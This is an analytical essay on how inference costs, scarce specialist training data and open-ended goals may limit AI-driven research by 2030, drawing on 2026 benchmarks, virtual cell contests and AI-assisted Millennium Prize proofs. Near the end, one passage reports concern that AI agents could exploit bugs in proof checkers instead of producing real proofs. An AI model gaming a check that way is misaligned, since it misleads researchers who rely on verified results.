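Amdahl's law does not include the cost of AI's work, and Anthropic's scenarios use a fixed cost of $30 per hour of an agent's time. Real prices differ enormously between models and change every few months. By 2030, an AI system might be able to do a research task but cost more than most laboratories can afford.

The cost of a task is a price multiplied by a quantity:

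cost per task = price per unit of computation × units used

AI companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of text slightly shorter than a word on average. They charge for the tokens a model reads and for those it writes, including its reasoning. At an average of $10 per million tokens, an agent that uses two million tokens to analyse a dataset costs $20. If it tries several methods and uses 20 million, the analysis costs $200.

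### How fast prices are falling

In 2025, Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of matching leading models' earlier scores on six benchmarks had fallen. The rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and scored 33% on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 scored 53% and cost 12 cents for the same number of tokens. The fastest falls had all come in the last year of the data, so Epoch AI was less sure that they would continue.

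Prices per token can mislead because reasoning models use far more tokens per task. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the best-value models. The rate varied widely, from 1.7-fold a year for the lowest band of GPQA scores to 31-fold for the highest.

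Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a similar range. In its example, reaching about 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold, which is still a rate of roughly fivefold per year.

Later estimates from 2026 disagree much more. Epoch AI reported in September that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. But *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the list price per token for a given capability fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and did not fall in the last six months. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) put the annual fall at about 70%.

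The estimates measure different things. According to Zhu, Epoch AI's figure comes from work by Emberson and Roodman on the cheapest way to complete a task at a given level. Zhu's index covers models across the whole market, including poor-value ones. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish that it had fallen. This is weak evidence against Epoch AI's figure, because the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier.

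Zhang and colleagues found that prices fall almost entirely because companies release better models, while the prices of existing models rarely change. A laboratory's savings therefore depend on how willing it is to change models. Developers also withdraw a model after about 16 months, so a six-year biomedical project would outlast four successive models. After each change, the researchers would have to check that their analyses still gave comparable results.

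The price of using AI can depend more on the choice of model than on the year. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found input prices ranging from 1 cent to $150 per million tokens. That 15,000-fold difference is larger than the 10,000-fold drop that would result if prices fell tenfold every year for four years.

### The race between price and use

If prices fall tenfold in a year and each task uses five times as much computation, the cost per task halves, but if prices fall fivefold and use grows tenfold, the cost doubles. Epoch AI was optimistic in 2025 because it expected prices to fall at least tenfold a year. At that rate, costs would decline even if inference compute grew as fast as training compute, which was four- to fivefold a year.

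The 2026 estimates make that conclusion less certain. The table shows how the cost of a task changes if the computation it uses grows fivefold each year.

| Estimated fall in price | Cost per task after one year | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| 40% a year (Zhu) | 3 times as high | 81 times as high |
| 70% a year (Zhang and colleagues) | 1.5 times as high | 5 times as high |
| 5-fold a year (low end, Gundlach and colleagues) | Unchanged | Unchanged |
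| 10-fold a year (Epoch AI, 2025) | Half | One sixteenth |
| 13-fold a year (Epoch AI, 2026) | About two fifths | About one forty-sixth |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The 40%, 70% and 10-fold estimates use prices per token, so growth in use includes any extra tokens that newer models need for the same work. The 5-fold and 13-fold estimates already account for those tokens, so in those rows use grows only if the tasks get harder. Fivefold annual growth for four years would also multiply the computation used per task by 625, and few laboratories would use that much unless computation became very cheap or very productive.

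The reason token use grows also matters. If an agent uses five times as many tokens because it now does a week's work instead of a day's, it costs more but replaces more labour. If it uses them to do the same day's work slightly better, it becomes less competitive with a person.

Researchers who always want the best model face rising costs. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running leading models on the same benchmark rose between 3- and 18-fold a year. At that rate, a job that cost $100 on the best model would cost between $900 and $32,400 on the best model two years later. A laboratory that only wanted the original quality would pay $1 for the job by then if prices fell tenfold a year.

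The philosopher Toby Ord, who is worried about the cost of the best models, asks in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether agents' costs are growing along with the length of the tasks they can do. He has also argued that recent training methods improve models largely by letting them make good use of longer outputs. Developers can spread the cost of training over millions of users, but longer outputs raise the cost of each use.

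Epoch AI accepts much of this argument but thinks the burden is temporary. It imagines an AI system that first does a complex programming job for $50,000. If prices fell tenfold each year, the same job would cost $500 two years later. It would cost $2,000 if they fell fivefold each year, and $18,000 if they fell at Zhu's rate of 40% a year. Epoch AI also warns that its estimate of a 5- to 10-fold annual fall may be too optimistic, because small, cheap models often do better on benchmarks than in practice.

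If the faster estimates are right, high costs delay the use of a new ability by a couple of years, so abilities that first appear in 2029 may still be expensive in 2030. Cost also affects benchmark trend curves, which track the best scores regardless of how much they cost to achieve. Gundlach and colleagues found that GPQA scores improved only about half as fast when they held the cost of running the benchmark constant. At that rate, a rise from 70% to 95% would take two and a half years, compared with 15 months on the ordinary curve. Scores in competition mathematics and programming depended much less on higher spending.

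### Will there be enough chips?

Falling prices would not help if there were too few chips to run the models. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 the world would have AI chips equivalent to 600 million H100s, the Nvidia processor that analysts use as a standard unit. It compared this with the number needed to give everyone doing remote-compatible work, meaning work that needs only a computer, a chip of their own:

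3 billion workers × 1/3 of the time at work × 1/4 of tasks remote-compatible = 250 million

Epoch AI expected at least half of all chips to run models rather than train them. That would leave at least 300 million chips for running models, enough to cover the 250 million needed but without much to spare.

The supply forecast looks reasonable so far. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026. At Epoch AI's projected growth rate of 2.3-fold a year, the total would reach 600 million in mid-2030. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. The second figure also accounts for chips' memory and the connections between chips.

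Demand is much less certain. The calculation assumes one chip per worker for convenience, and it has chips running only while people work. Agents can run continuously, and if every worker's agents did, the requirement would triple to 750 million chips, more than the forecast total. Epoch AI acknowledges that cost could become a long-term bottleneck if prices stop falling or if automation involves doing many more tasks than people do now. The second is quite likely in research, where scientists can always test another hypothesis or try another proof.

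In a general chip shortage, laboratories would have to outbid companies for chips. There might still be enough for science, because scientists are only a small part of the workforce.

### Three projects from 2026

The cheapest case is a set of 50 well-defined calculations in theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 49 correctly, at an average cost of under $3 each. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. At Anthropic's assumed rate of $95 an hour for a researcher, an eight-hour day costs $760, about 250 times as much as the model's answer. An hour of checking by a physicist would cost more than 30 times as much as the answer.

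Software projects can cost far more and still be good value. Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) describes how GitHub rebuilt the program that runs its Copilot agent, in more than 800,000 lines of code. One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work in three and a half months. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a team a year or two. Five people at $95 an hour would cost about $950,000 a year. GitHub could easily justify the expense, but the same amount would pay a university researcher for about eight months.

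OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If all the agents ran the whole time, those 880,000 agent-hours would have cost about $26 million at Anthropic's assumed $30 an hour. OpenAI's cost per hour may have been much lower, since it did not have to pay a retail price, but at anything above about $1.14 an hour, the computation would still have cost more than the $1 million prize.

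There were plenty of chips for the project. If each agent had needed one H100, the project would have used 0.05% of the world's supply in May 2026, though 2,000 such projects at once would have used all of it. If prices fell tenfold each year, a $26 million project would cost about $260,000 after two years, which a large research grant might cover. But by then, mathematicians would probably want to try problems that need even more computation.

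### Who pays for agents

Google DeepMind expects laboratories to spend more on agents in total even as the cost of a given ability falls, because agents will take on longer and more complex tasks. If the cost per task halves and a laboratory runs six times as many tasks, its bill triples.

In the wider market, spending on AI models has already grown even as the price of a given capability has fallen. Zhang and colleagues found that weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from many companies, rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, an increase of more than 13,000-fold. Spending there grew about twelvefold over a typical leading model's first year. Some of this growth came from new customers, and most are software developers rather than scientists, so university spending may rise much more slowly.

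Universities are poorly prepared for bills that grow this quickly because grants often fix budgets for several years. A researcher who applied in 2024 could hardly have known what agents would do or cost in 2026. Google DeepMind wants governments to consider larger research budgets or separate funds for agents, and compares the problem with giving scientists access to supercomputers. Google sells AI models and would benefit from such funding, but its concern about grants is reasonable.

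Without extra money, laboratories would have to cut other spending to pay for AI models. Google DeepMind expects junior scientists to worry that their institutions will buy tokens instead of hiring staff. Laboratories would have a strong incentive to do this if the saving were sixteenfold, as Anthropic assumes, but they might then have too few people to check the agents' results.

Access to computing power was already very unequal before agents became useful. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) reports that in April 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15%. It also analyses more than five million papers from 2000 to 2024. Papers that combined AI with supercomputing had a 16% predicted chance of introducing a term that later researchers reused, compared with 7 to 8% for papers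 that used only one and about 5% for papers that used neither.

Stronger research groups probably get access to better computers first, so the computers may not be the cause of their stronger research. Only about 1% of AI papers in 2024 mentioned using a supercomputer. Even allowing for papers that did not acknowledge one, most AI research was clearly done without a supercomputer. Scientists can rent time on a data centre without living near it, so for running AI agents, the ability to pay matters more than location.

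Poorer laboratories will still be able to use good models. Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offered the best value at low and medium cost. The most accurate models were mostly closed, sold only by their developers. Large buyers may also negotiate discounts, which the list prices Zhu studied do not include. The gap between rich and poor laboratories will therefore be widest in research that needs the newest models or many attempts.

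### Where cost limits research

Epoch AI did not consider cost a serious obstacle in any of the fields it examined. Later evidence gives little reason to disagree about software or predicting the behaviour of molecules. For mathematics, Epoch AI assumed that AI would cost about as much as existing software tools. That assumption is reasonable for checking a lemma or doing a calculation, but not for running thousands of agents on a famous problem.

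The cost of a result depends on how many attempts it takes and whether a computer can check them. If an attempt costs $3, one in a thousand succeeds, and a computer can recognise the success, each success costs $3,000. If a $95-an-hour researcher has to spend an hour checking every attempt, each success costs $98,000. Nearly all of that is for checking, so cheaper models would hardly help. Inference cost is most likely to limit searches that a computer can check, because researchers' time doesn't limit them first.

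AI accounts for a much smaller share of costs in laboratory science. The three-year biomedical project has 24 months of desk work and 12 months of experiments. Assuming 160 working hours a month, agents could do all the desk work for about $23,000 at Anthropic's rates, while a researcher's time for the experiments would cost about $182,000, before materials or equipment. Doubling the price of AI would raise the total by about 11%, compared with nearly 100% for a project that agents carried out entirely on computers. Inference prices therefore matter most to forecasts for mathematics and computer science, where AI can do the largest share of the work.

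## The shortage of specialist training data

Cheaper models won't help much in a field where nobody has collected the data needed to train them. Specialist data cover one scientific domain, such as the shapes of proteins or how cells react to drugs, and often require expensive measurements. Epoch AI expects such data to matter most when models can't learn the same thing from other sources and when collecting the data takes special skills or equipment.

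General-purpose models face a milder shortage. Their training datasets had been growing 2.7-fold a year, and Epoch AI thought the stock of public human-written text could run out before 2030, perhaps even before 2027. But developers can also use images, video and synthetic data (data generated by models or simulations). A biologist who needs data on how a liver cell reacts to a new compound usually has no such substitute.

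Epoch AI judged that a lack of specialist data did not look prohibitive in the fields it examined. However, its forecast for RNA, protein complexes and small molecules depended on scientists finding or generating enough data, and it left open whether other problems would be as well suited to data collection as protein structure had been. Its benchmark curves do not account for the supply of data, so a forecaster using them would notice a shortage only when scores fell below the curve.

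The record up to 2025 suggests that data supply matters a great deal. Stanford HAI found that the clearest breakthroughs came in fields with good data infrastructure, such as structural biology, rather than in fields with the most sophisticated mathematical models.

### Proteins and the molecules that bind to them

AlphaFold's developers had unusually good data. Biologists had been depositing measured protein structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971, and had published millions of protein sequences. The developers also had a fair test in CASP, a recurring contest in which teams predict the shapes of proteins and the organisers score every team in the same way. Channing and Ghosh (2025) argue in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* that CASP's clear statement of the problem mobilised a research community and laid the groundwork for AlphaFold.

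Interactions between molecules are much harder to measure comprehensively. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, so there are about 200 million possible pairs of proteins. The number of small molecules that might become drugs is far larger.

Prediction methods therefore work best on cases similar to their training data. Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo has designed proteins that bind to selected targets, without the usual screening of huge numbers of candidates. But prediction methods falsely predict many interactions between arbitrary pairs of proteins. The near-chance results on unfamiliar small molecules came from a 2024 test by the company Leash Bio. That test is now weak evidence about the best models. Epoch AI thought it plausible that interactions with randomly chosen targets would be fairly predictable by 2030.

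### What a smaller error costs

In many areas of machine learning, a model's error falls as a power of the amount of training data. As an illustration, suppose that:

E = k × D^(−0.3)

Here E is the error, D is the number of measurements and k is a constant. Halving the error takes about ten times as much data (2^(1/0.3) ≈ 10). The table applies this to a hypothetical laboratory that starts with 10,000 measurements and pays $50 for each.

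| Error compared with the start | Measurements needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 10,000 | $500,000 |
| One half | 101,000 | $5 million |
| One quarter | 1 million | $51 million |
| One tenth | 21.5 million | $1.1 billion |

If a robot cut the cost of each measurement to a tenth, the laboratory could halve its error once on the same budget. This assumes the exponent is −0.3. Halving the error would take only four times as much data if the exponent were −0.5, but 1,024 times as much if it were −0.1.

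Real data may not follow this curve. The formula treats every measurement as equally informative, but another 10,000 tests on familiar proteins may reduce the error less than a hundred on unfamiliar ones. Noise in the measurements can also limit how far the error can fall. More computation does not reliably make up for missing data. In *PerturbDiff* (2026), which presents a model of how single cells respond to interventions, larger models and more training compute did not uniformly improve the predictions.

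### How cells respond to genetic changes

Biologists have sequenced enormous amounts of DNA. OpenGenome2, a dataset from 2025, contains nearly 9.3 trillion base pairs, the units of DNA. Biologists have much less data on how living cells respond to interventions. To collect it, they often use a technique called CRISPR interference to reduce the activity of one gene (a "knockdown"), then measure the activity of thousands of other genes in each cell. A "virtual cell" model that predicted the results would let them try thousands of changes on a computer and test only the most promising in living cells.

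*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five foundation models, already trained on data from millions of cells, and two other deep learning models. The test used an experiment in which biologists had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The researchers trained the models on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then had them predict the effects of the other half. As a baseline, they added the separate effects of the two genes in each pair. Every model had a substantially larger error than this sum.

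The models did no better on single genes that were missing from their training data. None consistently beat a forecast that every gene would have the average effect. The most accurate method was a simple linear model trained on genetic changes in a different type of cell. Training on large atlases of undisturbed cells helped very little. For this task, data from a billion more undisturbed cells might be less useful than a much smaller set of data on genetic changes.

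Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cancer cells. But *Systema*, another benchmark from 2025, covered ten datasets and also found that simple averages performed about as well as established models. However, foundation models do better on some newer measures of accuracy, and the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out".

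The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, tested these models in a 2025 public contest that more than 1,200 teams entered. Its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that models got better at distinguishing the effects of different genes, but did not consistently outperform naive baselines. Almost all had a higher average error across all genes than the baseline.

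The 2026 contest was harder because teams had to predict the effects of 300 knockdowns in three cell types without any data on how those cells respond to genetic changes. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that many cells of medical interest are rare or do not grow outside the body, so biologists can't easily experiment on them.

Illumina, which makes DNA-sequencing machines, won Arc's virtual cell competition in November with a combined score of 0.44, while the next six teams scored between 0.31 and 0.34. According to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), the top five teams all started from real experiments on other cells and adjusted the results for the new cells. They could do this because public data from one widely used cell line already covered 277 of the 300 genes.

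The adjustments were too small. The leading models' predictions for the same knockdown in different cell types had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, compared with 0.55 for the real measurements. The models also predicted too many effects. A knockdown typically caused significant changes in 22 to 44 genes, but Illumina's model predicted about 500. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said the models did not yet add much to a measurement from another cell type.

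*A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) offers an explanation. Predictions from each of three foundation models were accurate when the true response resembled responses in the training data and poor when it did not. The paper proposes using the distance between a prediction and the nearest training example as a measure of confidence. This could help biologists decide which experiments they still need to run, though it would not improve the predictions themselves.

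### Weather archives and rare storms

Weather forecasters have plenty of data but few examples of the most destructive events. AI weather models learn from archives such as ERA5, which combine decades of observations with conventional simulations to reconstruct past global weather. These archives contain mostly ordinary weather, so a model can score well on average and still forecast extremes badly.

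Hurricane forecasts in 2026 show that a model can overcome a shortage of specialist training data. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts that are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), Michael Lowry compared the model with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% five days ahead, and their strength about as well.

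The 30% advantage may not last, since it comes from only part of one season. Still, it fits Epoch AI's expectation that the next gains would come from rare events. Models can probably learn something about hurricanes from ordinary days, because hurricanes follow the same physics as other weather.

Pooling data from many places can also help. Stanford HAI reports that AI models trained on hundreds of river basins together have consistently beaten conventional models of river flow. Climate prediction is harder because the archives contain no examples of the conditions expected decades from now. More instruments would improve weather forecasts, but only if the data arrive in time. Some field instruments upload their readings every few weeks, which is often enough for research but too late for forecasting the next day's weather.

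### How mathematics gets around the shortage

A research problem in mathematics may have only a handful of relevant papers. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that models might not be able to learn enough from so few, particularly because mathematicians publish finished proofs and seldom describe their failed attempts. Later evidence suggests that this shortage was less serious than it looked. In February 2026, mathematicians set ten research problems that they had kept unpublished so that they could not be in any model's training data. Google DeepMind reports that its system Aletheia achieved the best result, solving six within the week allowed.

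Models can generate their own training data wherever a computer can check the answers. Developers have a model attempt many solutions to a problem and reward the ones that pass. Epoch AI cites an estimate that, for the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, tens of millions of tokens of human-written material with checkable answers yielded trillions of tokens of generated data, roughly a 100,000-fold increase. The process also produces failed attempts, which journals leave out.

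Epoch AI cautioned that important abilities might lie outside what a model can generate from its existing knowledge. The results of 2026 make this less of a worry in mathematics, but it remains a serious one in biology. A model can generate a million plausible ways for a cell to respond to a drug, but computers cannot reliably identify which would occur in a real cell. Training on unchecked predictions could reinforce the model's mistakes.

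### Data that models can't use

Leaving out failures distorts the scientific record as well as shrinking it. Suppose chemists test 1,000 compounds and 20 work. If they publish all 20 successes but only five of the failures, a model trained on the papers will learn from data with an 80% success rate instead of 2%. Human researchers learn from the same biased literature, as Epoch AI points out, but they also hear about failures from colleagues and remember their own.

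Some results are hard to combine because their metadata, which explains what a dataset contains and how scientists collected it, is poor. Channing and Ghosh describe an effort to harmonise nine files from a cancer imaging archive. It took 329.5 hours over six months, about 37 hours per file, and only 41 fields appeared in three or more of the files. They blame incentives, since universities give little credit for this work when hiring and promoting researchers.

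Tidying old data can be very valuable. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers with no large laboratory, was runner-up in the 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge after combining 222 public datasets from 128 studies. The studies used different methods and sometimes different names for the same gene, so the team had to standardize the results before comparing them. Agents should make this kind of work easier, and Arc already uses them to find and clean single-cell data.

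Good records can't fix a study that has too few samples. Channing and Ghosh give the example of a cancer study that measures 10,000 genes in 100 patients. If none of those genes had anything to do with the disease, about 100 would still pass a statistical test with a 1% false-positive rate.

Some knowledge never becomes data. Google DeepMind gives the example of the know-how needed to get a cell line to grow, which takes years of practice and is hard to put into words. Laboratories can now write "skills" for their AI agents, usually simple text files that explain how to do a task, and can give the agents secure access to old notebooks. This should preserve some of the knowledge that would otherwise be lost when a postdoc leaves, but only what people can write down.

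### Programmes to produce more data

Illumina introduced its Billion Cell Atlas in 2026 to record how more than 200 disease-related cell lines respond to genetic changes. Illumina (2026) credits the atlas for its win in the Virtual Cell Challenge. The company has a commercial interest in this explanation because it sells the machines that such projects need, but the explanation is believable because Illumina had a large lead over teams with less data.

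Even a billion cells would cover only a fraction of the possible experiments. For the 2025 contest, Arc measured about 300,000 cells to study 300 genes, or roughly 1,000 cells per gene. At that rate, a billion cells would cover a million knockdowns, or 5,000 genes in each of 200 cell lines. Those 5,000 genes are about a quarter of human protein-coding genes, and the total leaves no cells for testing pairs of genes, drugs or different doses.

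Charities are paying for some of this work. In 2025, the Audacious Project, a TED funding programme, chose Arc Institute's virtual cell project as one of the projects to share $1.03 billion. Companies are contributing too. Leash Bio has collected large datasets on how small molecules interact with proteins and used some of them for public AI contests.

In November 2025, the US government launched the Genesis Mission, which Google DeepMind says will connect the experimental facilities of the Department of Energy's national laboratories with universities and the AI industry. The National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of laboratory facilities, as part of the push for automation. These programmes could produce a lot of training data, but better access to equipment will improve models only if laboratories share their results in a usable form. Google DeepMind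 therefore wants governments to fund new open datasets, and suggests that AI agents could eventually help decide which ones to create.

### Can reasoning or simulation replace measurements?

Better reasoning can extract more from what scientists already know. Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford University, was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two candidates from the literature, and Google DeepMind's AI system Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. Five drugs are too few to compare a scientist with an AI system, but Co-Scientist found useful candidates without new training data.

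Written knowledge can also improve predictions about cells. In *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026), a model that drew on text descriptions of genes was the best at predicting the most affected genes in one experiment. But on a dataset covering knockdowns across the genome, every model's predictions correlated only modestly with the real changes.

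New methods may also make better use of existing data. Stanford HAI reports that GPN-Star, a genomics model with 200 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers), outperformed one with 40 billion. This shows that larger models are not always better, but not that a model can work without data on the problem.

The case for simulation is strongest in physics and chemistry, where scientists know the underlying equations. OMol25, a dataset released in 2025, contains more than 100 million calculations of molecular properties, covering 83 elements. Nobody had to make or measure the molecules. GPhyT, a physics model trained on 1.8 terabytes of simulations, could handle some kinds of problems absent from its training data.

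A model trained on simulated data inherits the simulation's errors, and it can predict accurately without having learned the right rules. Channing and Ghosh cite a model that predicted the paths of planets very accurately but got the forces acting on them wrong. Scientists do not yet have equations for whole cells that are complete enough to generate reliable training data, so better models of cells will continue to depend on experiments.

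## Problems without a clear goal or an automatic check

A problem is open-ended to the extent that its goal, its method or its test of success is missing at the start. For example, when biologists choose which question to study, nobody can tell them in advance what a good choice looks like. Filling a gap in the data on a rare type of cell is less open-ended, because they already know what they would measure.

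Problems without a clear goal or an automatic check are hard for AI partly because of how developers train it. Developers can use Lean, a program that checks proofs, to decide which attempted proofs to reward, but no such program can score whether a proposed question about liver disease is worth studying. They can use the opinions of people or another model instead, but the AI they are training then learns what those judges prefer, including their mistakes.

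Benchmarks have the same bias towards gradable tasks, so most trend curves describe work near the top of this table.

| Work | Goal | Method | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics calculation | Exact | Mostly known | A computer compares numbers |
| Famous conjecture, with a formal proof | Exact | Unknown | A computer checks every step |
| Unpublished theorem, with a written proof | Exact | Unknown to the solver | Mathematicians read the proof |
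| Freelance project | A client's brief | Up to the worker | People compare it with a professional's work |
| Hypothesis about a biological puzzle | Loose | Up to the scientist | Experiments, which may take years |
| Choice of research question | None | None | Whether other scientists later find the answer useful |

### Calculations and unpublished theorems

In theoretical physics, AI can already do nearly all the work in the first row. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for unpublished problems whose answers a computer could check. Many contributors adapted a problem they had recently solved, for example by moving it from five-dimensional spacetime to four. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with web search and 46 without it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 both times. Each agent attempted the set only once under each condition, so a difference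 of three problems means little.

No agent solved the remaining problem, which asked for a differential equation that would produce a given curve. Solving it requires reading the question a little loosely, as researchers sometimes have to do with imprecise data. Answer keys can be wrong even for closed problems. For example, the graders at first marked several of Astra's other answers wrong, then found that the experts' solutions contained subtle errors and that Astra was right.

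Making a problem easy to grade can make it less open. One contributor asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical type of particle, turn into light inside a solid. The organisers specified a material and two masses, so the answer became a pair of numbers. A computer could then mark it, but the agent no longer had to decide what form a useful answer should take.

Physicists usually reach a calculation like this late in a project, after they have built a theory, asked a question of it and turned that question into something they can compute. Chandra and colleagues report that agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. In their experience, when a problem proves too hard, agents are poor at replacing it with an easier one that is just as interesting. When asked for new problems, agents dwell on details that physicists find dull. The physicists acknowledge that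 they can't quantify these impressions and that colleagues may have had different experiences.

Running costs probably don't explain the lack of breakthroughs. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) evaluated agents on end-to-end physics research, and Astra averaged 1.7 hours and $27 per task at its highest setting. That $27 is about 12 times the cost per problem in Chandra's set, but it would pay for only 17 minutes of a researcher's time at Anthropic's assumed rate of $95 an hour.

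Mathematicians have tested AI on proofs as well as final answers. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) contains ten unpublished problems, six of which Google DeepMind's Aletheia solved. That first round was an informal experiment, but for *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) the organisers tested and graded four systems themselves between March and June: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic programs that direct publicly available models.

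People have to read these proofs, which makes the test slower and more expensive than comparing numbers. The questions are still easier than open research in one respect, because the authors had already proved each statement. They knew that a person could find a proof, which a mathematician working on an unsolved problem doesn't know.

### Navier–Stokes and Riemann

AI-assisted proofs resolved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in autumn 2026. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds from a smooth start. According to Quanta Magazine, the prize version allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid.

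People had already found promising ways to attack it. Terence Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed. They add small, rapidly varying ripples to an existing flow, and the flow amplifies the ripples exponentially until they dominate it. They then repeat the process with still finer ripples. Their earlier results needed a force that was not completely smooth. With significant input from AI, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge extended the approach to smooth forces for several fluid equations.

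Buckmaster posted about this work hours before OpenAI announced its own Navier–Stokes solution, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours were already circulating about the origins of OpenAI's proof, and that the company denied all allegations. It is therefore hard to say how much of the idea came from OpenAI's agents, although 10,000 of them clearly did a great deal of the work.

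In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved blowup with no outside force, again with heavy use of AI. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says the proof follows one of the routes mathematicians expected. A computer first builds an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then turns it into an exact one.

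The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where a particular function equals zero, which help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. In August 2026, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove it. Claude failed but raised the share of zeros known to obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that AI proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, in October and that human experts worked through the argument. Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November.

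Alpöge contributed substantially to the proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta report that he gave Claude repeated expert guidance over months, whereas most results in OpenAI's October mass release came from a single prompt. But *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Because a person and an AI system found the proof together, it is weak evidence of whether Claude could have found it alone.

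In *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026), the mathematician Qi Guo lists the human contributions that should earn credit, starting with choosing the problem. Choosing the Riemann hypothesis took almost no judgement, because mathematicians had agreed for generations that it mattered.

### Hard is not the same as open-ended

Alpöge's proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it within a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement, and several separately written checkers accepted every step.

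The Riemann hypothesis was as hard as any problem in mathematics, but its goal was exact and a computer could check a proof. Choosing a good first project for a doctoral student is much easier, since experienced professors do it every year, but no computer can check whether the choice is good. A problem's difficulty depends on how much searching and insight a solution takes, while its open-endedness depends on how much people have left unspecified. AI's record on hard problems is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on open-ended ones.

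An automatic check is useful for training only if a model can't cheat it. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner has not seen one do so without being told to. Breitner wrote one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, and it comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. Hardly any test in the experimental sciences could be made that secure.

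Forecasters struggled even with the Riemann hypothesis, a hard but well-specified problem. After Claude's attempt in August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that neither people nor AI had made progress on it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050, and that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. If a computer can recognise success, a system can keep trying until one attempt works, so a failure in August is weak evidence of what will happen in November.

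Mathematicians want more from a proof than Lean can check. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) describes a widespread view that proofs were always a proxy for the real goal, human understanding. Before the Navier–Stokes solution appeared, Tao (2026) argued that the problem had little direct practical importance, and warned that a mostly AI-generated answer could spoil it as a source of further advances. If developers reward a model only for valid proofs, its training does not favor proofs that help people understand the mathematics.

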